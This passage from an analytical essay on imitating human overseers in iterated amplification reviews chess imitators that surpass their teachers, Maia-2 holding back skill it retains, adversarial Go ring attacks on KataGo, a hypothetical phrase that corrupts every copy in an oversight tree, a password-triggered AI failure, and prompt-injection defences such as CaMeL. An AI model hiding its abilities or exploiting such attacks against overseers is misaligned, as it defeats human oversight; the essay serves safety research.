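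To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models on games from Lichess, a free chess website. Chess is suitable because ratings measure how well people play and the site stores every move. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of a game, without being given the rules, the players' ratings or the positions of the pieces. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

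At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model's gap of about 500 points is large, since under the standard Elo formula a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91 per cent of the available points. At ordinary temperatures, neither model exceeded the rating limit of the players it was trained on.

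Much of the gain came from a few important moves. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. Small differences also add up over a game. A player who avoids serious mistakes on 95 per cent of moves has about a 13 per cent chance of getting through 40 moves without one, compared with 45 per cent for a player who avoids them on 98 per cent.

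The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, the better players' choices did vary less. The evidence comes from only three models, so this explanation remains a hypothesis, but it fits the idea that training keeps the errors people share and loses their random ones.

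In familiar conditions, the first two models lost a limit on how reliably people use what they know. Nearly every position after about the fifteenth move was new, but it still came from the same sort of game. Zhang and colleagues stress that they found no evidence of a model producing solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

The same thing happened to Maia, a chess model designed to play like a person of a given strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes nine versions, one for each rating band from the 1100s to the 1900s, each trained on 12 million games by players in that band. Each version plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of zero.

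Every version of Maia plays better than the people it learned from. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose mistakes tend to average out. On Lichess, this version has been rated 1582 in slow games and 1459 in a faster format. The average player on the site was rated 1525 when Maia came out, so a model trained on the games of clearly below-average players has performed at roughly an average level. The exact gap is uncertain because ratings in different formats aren't directly comparable and people who choose to play a bot may not be typical opponents.

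Maia played better than the players it copied but kept their human style. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how often each version predicted the move a person had made, using about 500,000 positions for each range of ratings. The 1100 version predicted up to 50.8 per cent of the moves correctly, and the 1900 version up to 52.9 per cent. Ordinary chess engines never exceeded 46 per cent on players in these ranges. Each version was most accurate on players rated close to those it was trained on, usually one range higher. So Maia kept much of what distinguishes weaker players from stronger ones.

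### Knowledge the overseer lacks

In the chess experiments with a rating limit, the models learned only from weak players. A language model has usually trained on much broader material before anyone asks it to copy a particular worker. That material may include thousands of descriptions of advance-fee fraud, even if the worker has never heard of it.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how a model combines knowledge from different people. They gave simulated experts facts about invented people and places, so that the language models couldn't already know the answers. Each expert wrote short paragraphs stating its beliefs, some of which were false. The researchers trained the models on these paragraphs, then had them complete statements such as "The capital of … is".

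They first gave each expert a random set of errors. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of τ = 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The averaging effect is the same as in chess, but here the model gained knowledge that none of the experts had in full.

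The next experiment gave the experts different specialities and made them write more often about what they knew. Let g(a|x) be the chance that text about topic x comes from expert a, and rₓ(a) that expert's average score on the topic. Abreu and colleagues prove that, for a model to beat both of two experts a and b, it must be true that

E over x of [ (rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x)) ] > 0.

For a model that copies several experts to outperform each of them on average, the expert who writes more about a topic must tend to be the one who is better at it. Suppose a bank clerk is right about fraud 90 per cent of the time and about tax 50 per cent of the time, while an accountant is the reverse. If the clerk writes 80 per cent of the text about fraud and the accountant writes 80 per cent of the text about tax, a model that copies the mixture is right 82 per cent of the time on both subjects.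 Either expert alone would average 70 per cent. This improvement doesn't require lowering the temperature, so using τ = 1 doesn't preserve individual ignorance when experts write mostly about their own subjects.

In the experiment, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each knew only 1 per cent of the facts. On familiar inputs, it did not keep the limits of each expert's knowledge, because at least one expert had written about each fact. A project that divides its training questions among a thousand workers could have the same effect if workers tend to answer the questions they know most about, though assigning questions at random would weaken the effect.

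The last experiment required the model to combine facts that no single expert knew together. One expert might know where a singer was born and another who governs that town, and the model had to name the person who governs the singer's birthplace. It was trained on 80,000 combined facts that individual experts did know. On new combinations it was right 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies. Allowing the model to write down the intermediate step raised its score to over 60 per cent. The model did better on these new inputs than any of its teachers, but it was much less reliable than on facts that someone had stated directly.

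These experiments used invented facts to exclude what the models had learned earlier, which would usually be an ordinary language model's main source of extra knowledge. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, predicted 53.7 per cent of people's chess moves, compared with 52.0 per cent for a later version of Maia, which was built for this task. GPT-3.5 had the advantage of seeing the earlier moves, but it was not designed to play chess.

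### A copy that plays badly on purpose

A model may reproduce a person's mistakes while keeping information that would let it avoid them. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) looked for such information inside Maia-2, a version of Maia that uses a single network to predict what a player with a given rating would do in a chess position. Because the rating is an input, the researchers could change it while keeping the network and the position the same.

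The researchers collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 chose a serious blunder when imitating players at the lowest rating and the best move when imitating those at the highest. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read 172 chess concepts from the network's internal activity, such as whether an opponent was threatening a particular piece. The probes were about 96 per cent accurate, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others, so the network seemed to store this information in much the same form whether imitating a beginner or a strong player.

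Next they retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move and contains 8.2 per cent of its parameters. They trained a separate version of this layer for each of 71 concepts and tested each one on positions it hadn't seen. They also tried amplifying the internal features most closely associated with each concept, without retraining the network.

| Rating given to Maia-2 | Best move, unchanged | Best move, features amplified | Best move, last layer retrained |
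|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

A last layer trained only on the network's activity at the highest rating still found the best move 80.0 per cent of the time in the lowest group. Amplifying random features instead raised the figure only from 14.4 to 16.3 per cent. The network therefore had information that it didn't use in its weaker play but could use after a small change.

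Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve at its highest setting, so the numbers don't measure its play in general. Each retrained layer helped mostly with its own concept and often made play worse in positions that involved other concepts. The concepts covered only the current position, not plans several moves ahead. A real beginner may also see that a piece is under attack and still choose the wrong move, so the study doesn't show that Maia-2 knows concepts that beginners lack.

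Maia-2 shows that a model's answers can reflect a skill limit that the model itself doesn't have. It learned from players of all ratings, much as a language model learns from writers of all abilities. When it imitates a weak player, it still retains most of what it learned from strong ones. Someone who tested only its weak play would badly underestimate what it could do after a little retraining.

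Studies of language models that play students, which teachers might use to try out exam questions or practise tutoring, suggest a similar problem. Jiao and colleagues review this work and report that models vary in how well they match a given level of ability, and that simulated novices may still reason like experts. A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the knowledge the student lacks, and may use it to choose a convincing mistake. A model can therefore fail to keep a student's limits of knowledge even on ordinary exam questions.

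Jiao and colleagues' experiments don't settle what happens in language models, where ability is harder to measure than in chess. The researchers say their results don't show that language models work in the same way or deliberately hide what they can do.

### Memory and time

Even an overseer who is allowed to read freely forgets some of what she reads. By the end of a 1,280-word letter, she may not remember how the second paragraph was worded. A Transformer that copies her has the entire letter in its input when it writes its answer. It may imitate the effects of her forgetting, but its design doesn't make it forget.

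In 2025, Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. Bowers and colleagues then tested Centaur on digit span, the number of digits that someone can repeat after hearing them once. Most people can repeat about seven. Centaur could repeat far longer strings than any ordinary person, and in a reaction-time task it gave response times too short for a human.

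These failures involve limits on memory and speed that come from the human body and brain. Centaur could learn these limits only from patterns in people's answers. Digit-span tests usually stop soon after a person starts failing, so the data probably contain few examples of people attempting very long strings. The model therefore had little evidence that a person would fail on them, and repeating digits that are already in its input is easy. The reaction times are simpler to explain, because a language model generates them as text and they don't measure how long it took to respond.

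Chess models show the same difference between predicting a limit and being subject to it. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a model that imitates which moves people make, how they ponder, and when they resign. Allie might predict that a player would think for forty seconds about a difficult position, but that prediction doesn't restrict how much computation Allie uses to choose a move.

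Designers can also leave the effects of a time limit out of the data by accident or for convenience. When Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3, the newest version of Maia, they discarded moves by players with less than 30 seconds left because such moves are erratic. This makes sense for predicting ordinary play, but it left Maia-3 with no examples of how people behave in a real rush. If a project discards hurried or careless answers before training, its model will likewise learn only from workers who had time to think.

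Directly restricting a model's computation can make it weaker without making it err as weaker people do. Chess programs such as Stockfish examine possible continuations to a chosen depth, and websites make them easier to beat by reducing that depth. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such versions. The versions' moves matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves, and every version matched strong players more often than weak ones. We therefore can't assume that an imitator with a thirty-second limit will behave like a person with thirty seconds.

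The chess results also give some support to Cohen and Hutter's view that superhuman planning is of little use in imitating people. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search ahead before predicting a move, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. More recent methods can use search without this loss, but they gain little from it. In the comparison by Monroe and colleagues, search raised the rate at which Allie matched human moves only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent, while Maia-3 reached 57.1 per cent without search.

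### Where a copy falls short

The most accurate human imitator in that comparison scored only 57.1 per cent, but part of the shortfall is unavoidable. If a player is equally likely to choose either of two moves, even a perfect copy of her can't predict her choice more than half the time. A model could therefore match a person's probabilities exactly and still have a low score. The score alone doesn't show how much of the error comes from the person's inconsistency and how much from the model.

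Some of it does come from the model, because better designs have raised the score. The information the model receives also matters. Players' earlier moves give clues about their plans, and giving Maia the previous six moves by each player raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. In the letter example, a worker might judge a phrase threatening partly because of something she read in the newspaper that morning. A model that never saw the newspaper can't reproduce that judgement, except as unexplained variation.

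Imitators also copy people's mistakes less well than their good decisions. Maia's accuracy fell as the quality of the human move got worse. Anderson and colleagues found that when someone gave away a queen, Maia predicted the exact blunder a little over 25 per cent of the time. Maia still predicted large mistakes better than other chess engines did. But a copy is least accurate about the person's weaknesses, which are what developers most need to know about if their safety case depends on those weaknesses.

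Abreu and colleagues found that their model combined facts much better when it wrote out the fact that connected one step to the next. The distilled model X in the 2018 experiments had no such steps to learn from. It coped with well-defined puzzles, but with messier human knowledge, a model that answers in one step may fail to combine facts that the tree of workers would have combined easily. Such a model could know more than any one worker but reason worse than the whole tree.

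So the same copy can be better than the overseer at one task and worse at another. Suppose an overseer catches 70 per cent of veiled threats and 70 per cent of fraudulent bills. A copy might catch 95 per cent of the threats, because her misses were random, but only 45 per cent of the bills, because she tended to overlook one kind of bill and the copy always does. On an equal mixture of threats and bills, the overseer and the copy would each score 70 per cent, and anyone who compared only these totals would think the copy had kept her limits exactly.

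### When exceeding the overseer matters for safety

It is safe for a copy to add correctly where the worker sometimes slips, or to recognise a threat consistently, and users want these improvements. When a copy exceeds people only by averaging, each of its answers is one that people often gave to similar questions, so an inspector who has read many workers' answers should recognise it. However, a long series of such answers may achieve something that none of the workers could.

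Extra knowledge is a bigger concern if the safety case relied on the model lacking it. Suppose developers argue that a bookkeeping model can't help anyone break into a bank's computers because none of the bookkeepers it copies knows how. This would be reasonable if the model had learned only from the bookkeepers, but their ignorance is almost irrelevant if it began as a general language model. The model may answer every bookkeeping question exactly as they would and still be able to explain how to break in when somebody asks in another way.

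Some designs also rely on the limits of human memory. They divide a plan into parts and count on people to forget the parts they saw earlier, so that no worker knows the whole plan. A model that imitates these workers can put the parts together if its input includes all the earlier ones, even if no person would have remembered them. If the software clears the input between calls, the protection remains, but it comes from the software rather than from imitating people.

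Time limits can fail in the same way if developers assume that a worker with thirty seconds is too rushed to invent a convincing lie. A model that copies the worker isn't rushed in this way and can draw on work already done in training. A safety case that relied on checking every answer against evidence would be less affected, because it wouldn't depend on the worker being too slow to deceive anyone.

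Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky depends on such a comparison. His overseer has to be smarter than the model to recognise when it is pursuing something harmful. Copies of the model may keep her ahead in later rounds, but in the first round she works alone. When Christiano described the scheme, he could expect the first model to be a poor imitation of her. If a project started from a current language model, she would have to supervise a copy that already knows far more than she does in that first round.

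## Hostile inputs to the trained imitator

Ordinary chess games and quiz questions show how a copy differs from people when nobody is trying to trick it. A fraudster who writes to the letter system chooses every word on purpose and needs only one letter that works. An imitator could fail on that letter for any of three reasons:

- It copied a weakness from the human overseer.
- Training created a weakness that the human doesn't have.
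- The letter is larger or stranger than anything the human saw, so the training data contain no human answer to copy.

Developers can often give the human the same input to tell whether the model copied a weakness from her or training created it. If she fails too, the model probably copied the weakness. This test is less useful for a 1,280-word letter in a system where nobody may read more than ten words. Developers could break the rule and show her the whole letter, but they would learn how she behaves as a high-bandwidth overseer, which isn't the behaviour the model learned to copy.

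### Weaknesses that come from the human

Christiano began his October 2016 proposal for security amplification by listing ways human judgement can fail: trickery, threats, faults in the software that collects people's judgements, and weirdness in the style of *Snow Crash*, a novel in which looking at an image can destroy someone's mind. He thought any agent trained to imitate people or win their approval would inherit such flaws. He wrote that inputs that make people behave badly "would also cause a competent human-imitator to behave badly".

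The word "competent" matters because a poor copy may fail to learn the weakness, along with much else. The sampling temperature also affects how often a copy gives in. Suppose a ten-word threat gets a worker to write "nothing unusual" 30 per cent of the time, and she reports the threat the rest of the time. A copy that has learned her probabilities exactly gives in 30 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 16 per cent at 0.5, and almost never near 0. If the threat works on her 70 per cent of the time, the copy gives in 84 per cent of the time at 0.5 and almost always near 0. A low temperature protects the copy from attacks that seldom work on people, but makes it more vulnerable to those that usually do.

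Christiano hoped to remove human weaknesses over several rounds by splitting questions into safer pieces. He conceded in the same proposal that this would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human. Training would leave others, and some kinds of model might be unable to represent or learn a secure way of behaving. He said these problems would need separate solutions.

The two sources of weakness can also combine over several rounds. From the second round on, the overseer relies on answers from an earlier model. If training gave that model a weakness, the next model may copy it just as it would copy a human weakness. Splitting might remove the weakness at that point, but each new distillation could add more.

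### Dai's objection about smarter attackers

Wei Dai had questioned Christiano about this when they discussed Christiano's claim that controlling AI and securing computer systems were basically the same problem. Dai hoped the two weren't so alike that an AI would literally have to withstand hostile inputs. Christiano would be happy with a system that withstood attackers no smarter than the best AI anyone could make with the available computing power. He didn't ask for protection against every attacker, since a powerful enough one can always break a system's physical security.

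Dai knew of two ways to make a computer system secure. One is to prove it secure, but it seemed very hard to define "no smarter than the best AI" formally enough to make the proof any easier. The other is to find its weaknesses before an attacker does, which doesn't work if the attacker is even slightly smarter than the defenders.

Christiano thought the only plausible option was adversarial training, in which a "red team" searches for inputs that make the model fail and the model then trains on them. Dai replied that the weaknesses a red team finds depend on its abilities, so another AI with different abilities could find others, even without more computing power. The red team also has to learn from a human judge what counts as a catastrophe, so it may miss any that the judge can't recognise.

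Christiano answered that he didn't have a solution "or anything close" but saw a plausible approach, which he then set out as security amplification. He also told Dai that security amplification would never fix the weaknesses that the learning process introduced. So even if it worked perfectly, developers would need adversarial training or something better to deal with those weaknesses, and Dai's objections to adversarial training would still apply.

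Another participant described an AI that fails only when its input contains a certain password. An outside attacker would have trouble finding the password, but the AI itself might be better able to cause the failure. A red team is also an outsider, so developers would learn very little if it found nothing.

### Three ways to fail on the same letter

The same three sources produce different failures in a copy of one worker and a copy of the whole tree.

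| Source of the failure | Copy of one worker | Copy of the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| The human's own weakness | A ten-word threat that works on the worker also works on her copy | A kind of fraud that no worker recognises also gets past the copy |
| Training | A harmless phrase makes the copy answer "nothing unusual" | A harmless phrase somewhere in the letter changes the verdict |
| An input unlike anything the human saw | Ten words of random symbols | A forty-word argument that no worker could read in full |

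When 255 copies of a worker judge the letter, one reader's failure can spread because its answer becomes part of another copy's input. The reader can hide only its own ten words directly, since 127 others still report on the rest. But suppose a five-word phrase makes any copy that reads it repeat the phrase, whatever else is in the input. If a fraudster puts the phrase in the letter, it corrupts one reader, whose answer corrupts the combiner above, and so on through all seven levels to the final verdict, because every call uses the same model.

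It is hard to imagine a five-word phrase that would make every human worker repeat it. But training may have made the imitator vulnerable to such a phrase, and tests on human workers can't show whether it did. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ five-word phrases, too many to try.

A copy of the tree has a different problem with the forty-word argument, which would persuade anyone who read it in full. If the copy began as a language model, it learned from a great deal of human writing before it saw any verdicts, so it may respond to the argument much as a person would, a weakness it didn't learn from the tree.

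### Images that mislead networks and hurried people

Christiano argued in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that much of machine learning is imitation, though people don't usually describe it that way. Object recognition systems, for example, copy the people who label images. An image that misleads both the system and people might therefore exploit a weakness the system inherited from its labelers.

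Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, looked for such images. They gave ten image-recognition networks a layer that blurs images roughly as the human eye does, then made small but visible changes to photographs until the networks mistook a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake, or broccoli for cabbage, or the reverse. Changes that fool several networks at once are more likely to fool others. The changes worked between 57 and 89 per cent of the time on two networks that the team hadn't used to make the images.

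The team showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. A rapid series of random patterns followed every image, and people pressed one of two buttons to say what they had seen. To check whether people made more mistakes simply because the changes spoiled the picture, the researchers also turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. This version altered the two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images. The table shows how many people did worse when the changes were the right way up.

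| Objects | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered photographs | Less accurate than with the changes upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another test, neither answer was right. For example, people might see a picture of an aeroplane that the researchers had altered to make networks report a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of objects, people were more likely than chance to choose the answer that the changes favoured. The effect was clear when they answered quickly but not statistically significant when they took longer.

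With unlimited time to look, people generally identified the altered images correctly. Elsayed and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The brain has many connections that feed information back or sideways, which these networks lack, and those connections may make people more resistant once the brain has time to use them. Alternatively, people may still be highly vulnerable to images that nobody can find by attacking networks of this kind.

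Whether an image exploits a weakness the network shares with humans or one that training created therefore depends on which human the network is compared with. The networks share their mistakes with people who have 63 milliseconds to look at the image. The people who labelled the training photographs presumably had longer and would not have made these mistakes. A strict time limit may therefore give the overseer more of the network's weaknesses, although a worker with thirty seconds for ten words is far less rushed than anyone in this experiment.

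The study only partly supports Christiano's claim about inheritance. Its attacks on networks carried over to people, while he claims that attacks on people carry over to their imitators. If the human labels were correct, the networks probably didn't learn these mistakes from them. Hurried people and networks may instead rely on some of the same edges and textures to recognise objects.

### A Go program that loses to a weak player

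The evidence that training creates weaknesses of its own is stronger, and much of it comes from Go. KataGo is an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but had no access to the numbers inside it.

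The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

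Another attacker, trained against the defended version, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

The attacker loses to amateurs, so amateurs can handle inputs that defeat KataGo, even though KataGo would easily beat them in an ordinary game. In the notation for attacks, C(M) contains inputs that are not in C(H), and a safe imitator must avoid this. The attack is also simple enough for a person to use. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from records of the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

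KataGo normally searches before it moves, calling its network many times to examine possible continuations. More search made the attack less effective but didn't stop it. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, and 72 per cent when it examined 10 million. The second figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58 to 84 per cent. Examining 10 million positions takes KataGo more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

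### Attempts to defend the program

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start a small share of its practice games. The original attacker soon won almost no games. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved program, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, in case the original design was the problem.

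| Program under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | First ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | First ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, after practice with rings | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after more practice | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
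| KataGo in May 2024, after more practice | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, a new kind of trick, KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

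The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, a newly trained attacker could hardly win once KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, though the last attacker in the series still beat it when it searched many more. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In their nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure, so faster ways of finding attacks could help the defenders.

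However, KataGo learned too narrowly from each attack. Most of the successful attacks used rings that differed in size, position, or the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and can defend against all the variants about equally well, but KataGo had to learn many of them separately. Rings are presumably rare when KataGo plays itself, so the first attack may have succeeded because KataGo had trained on few similar positions. Adding rings to its training covered those particular positions but still left out others.

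### How far KataGo resembles iterated amplification

KataGo learns from its own search, as AlphaGo Zero did, and Cotra compared AlphaGo Zero with iterated amplification. The search corresponds to the Amplify step of the training loop, and the training corresponds to the Distill step.

The comparison is useful because the attack defeats the search as well as the network. When a network misjudges rings, a search that relies on it can misjudge them too, and even ten million calls to the flawed network didn't reliably correct the mistake. The next network then learns from that search. A team of model helpers could pass on a weakness in the same way.

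Unlike KataGo's training, though, iterated amplification includes a human. An amateur can spot the threat to a ring of stones, but KataGo's search has no human input. Even in iterated amplification the human's role is limited, because she may see only ten words, and in later rounds a model may take her place. She could still teach the system a method for checking such positions, while KataGo had no teacher who knew one.

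The training inputs also differ. KataGo's games against itself may never explore certain kinds of position, and Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the weakness now that they have ruled out the type of network as the cause. A letter system can train on real letters, including ones from fraudsters. However, KataGo's failure shows up in the result of the game, while a wrong verdict on a letter may never be noticed.

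The Go results are good evidence that training can create weaknesses that people don't have, and that neither great skill nor repeated use of the same model necessarily removes them. We can't infer from them how common such weaknesses are in models that copy human answers.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Tseng and colleagues published the final version of their study in April 2025, and no later study seems to have produced a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers. KataGo's developers have since added support for transformers, which they describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Transformers may make KataGo a better player, but the one that Tseng and colleagues trained had the same weakness to rings.

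Language models are the most likely starting point for an imitator today, and they have also failed badly on hostile inputs. Tseng and colleagues list them alongside Go programs and image classifiers. Developers train newer models to resist known attacks, so an attack that worked in 2024 may no longer work. In Go, however, defended programs often resisted old attacks but lost to new ones. To judge whether a current model is secure, researchers would need attacks developed against that model.

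### Practising on a frozen model

The Go attackers could practise millions of times on an opponent that never learned from the experience, but nobody can do this to a human worker. Suppose a model that imitates a worker fails on one in a million ten-word phrases. If each letter contains 128 phrases, about one ordinary letter in 7,800 would trigger a failure. A fraudster who can try 1,000 phrases a second on the model would find a failure in about 17 minutes. At ten seconds a phrase, the same search on the worker would take 116 days without a break, and she would surely notice something was wrong.

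The search doesn't require a human fraudster, or anyone who intends an attack, because training rewards whatever raises the score. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers helper models that help train a more powerful main model. If the main model trains on a signal from the helpers, training gives it an incentive to exploit their weaknesses. The essay points out that the "adversary" may be a relatively stupid optimisation process, such as gradient descent.

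This affects the choice between reward and imitation in distillation. If an overseer scores the model's answers with the help of earlier models, an answer that tricks those helpers can earn a high score. Christiano worried about the same problem with human judges, since optimising hard for their approval would probably find the cases where their judgement is unreasonable. Training a model only to predict the overseer's answers doesn't reward it for tricking anyone. The essay mentions iterated amplification as a case where designers might be able to control the pressure to trick evaluators. Imitation removes most of that pressure during training, but it doesn't stop an outsider from searching for attacks later.

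### Whether narrow reading protects the copy

Hiding part of the input can stop an attack. Before the Go studies, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against simulated robots in several games. MIT Technology Review reported that, in soccer and running games, the attacker sometimes never stood up, but its movements made its opponent collapse or wriggle in circles. The opponents did far better when they couldn't see the attacker. They could still play without seeing it, but a worker has to see at least part of a letter to judge it.

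A ten-word limit hides most of the letter from each copy and greatly reduces the number of inputs an attacker can send it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁵¹²⁰ possible letters of 1,280 words but only 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word inputs. That is still far too many to test, and some of these inputs may exploit weaknesses from training.

Testers can try threats, bribes and upsetting stories on a human worker, because they know what affects people. They have no similar way to find a phrase like "blue ladder invoice Tuesday", which would merely puzzle a person but might make a copy report that the letter is harmless. Christiano's guess that 10⁸ random questions would probably contain no attack was about people, so it doesn't automatically apply to a model, even one that has matched a person on every question so far.

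The Go results don't settle how well limiting a model to small inputs would work, because KataGo's inputs are large. A full-sized board has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. The vision transformer also misjudged rings on an 11-by-11 board, but even that board allows up to about 10⁵⁸ arrangements of stones. Nobody in these studies attacked a model that could receive only 10⁸ different inputs, few enough that developers could consider testing them all.

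Go also shows how small messages can build up. An attacker has at most 362 choices per turn, including a pass, so one move carries at most about 8.5 bits, well below the 26.6 bits in a choice among 10⁸ inputs. But the stones stay on the board, and 50 moves can carry up to 425 bits. A copy that remembers earlier messages would be exposed to the same buildup.

Short inputs make failures easier to study. If a copy gives a strange answer to ten words, anyone can read them and see that the answer is wrong, and developers can ask the worker what she would have written. A copy of the whole tree has neither this advantage nor the protection of the ten-word limit.

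## Ways to keep a trained imitator within the limits

Designers can enforce a limit outside the model by controlling what it receives, or they can test and train the model until it behaves as though it had the limit. With the first method, a ten-word limit protects a model that imitates one worker as long as the software that splits up the letter enforces it. Both methods become harder in later rounds, when a model takes over the human's part and the next model learns from its answers.

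### Limits enforced by software

In 2025, three research teams built systems that control what input language models receive. The teams weren't testing low-bandwidth oversight, so the parallels with it are an interpretation of their designs.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps a long text out of the model's input by storing it as a variable in a Python session. The model is given little more than the question and the text's length, and it writes code to search the text, print parts of it, or pass parts to another model. The variable's name works much like a pointer in meta-execution, because the model can pass the text on without having read it.

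One of their tests has questions about pairs of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored under 0.1 per cent when it received the list directly and 58 per cent when it used the programming session. It scored 91 per cent on another test, which covers 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens (words or parts of words), far more than GPT-5 can take in at once.

The team also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 1,000 records of a much larger model working in this way. The trained version beat the original by 28.3 per cent on average. Its training data were close to decomposition traces, although a model had produced them, and the trained model is more like H′ in the 2018 experiments than X. It still splits up the work in use, and the text stays outside its input.

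However, the design does not set a small limit on reading. The model can write code to print a passage whenever it wants to read one, and its instructions encourage it to give helpers up to about 500,000 characters at a time. It would probably give a 1,280-word letter to one helper whole. Designers who wanted a ten-word limit would have to program the session to refuse longer pieces. Until they did, an attack in the text could reach the model that writes the code.

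In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) gave each model call a small, fixed amount to read. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Each call received only a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

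The software asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong. If a single answer is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of getting all s steps right is at least

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

If each answer is wrong 0.2 per cent of the time, roughly the rate the team measured, then without voting the chance of finishing the puzzle is less than one in 10⁹⁰⁰. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes raises the chance to about 99 per cent, and the system did finish without an error.

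This kind of voting is a form of reliability amplification and has the same weakness. If a position misled the model into the same wrong move 70 per cent of the time, that move would win the vote about 93 per cent of the time. The run visited only about 0.03 per cent of the 3.5 billion legal positions, and a person had supplied the strategy. The study therefore supports using short inputs to control ordinary errors over a very long task, but it didn't test them against attacks, since nobody was choosing positions to mislead the model.

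*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that defends against prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email that tells an assistant to forward its user's files. CaMeL uses two models. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, but never reads emails or documents. A second model reads those and extracts the details that the program needs. It can't use tools, and its answers go into the program's variables without passing through the planning model.

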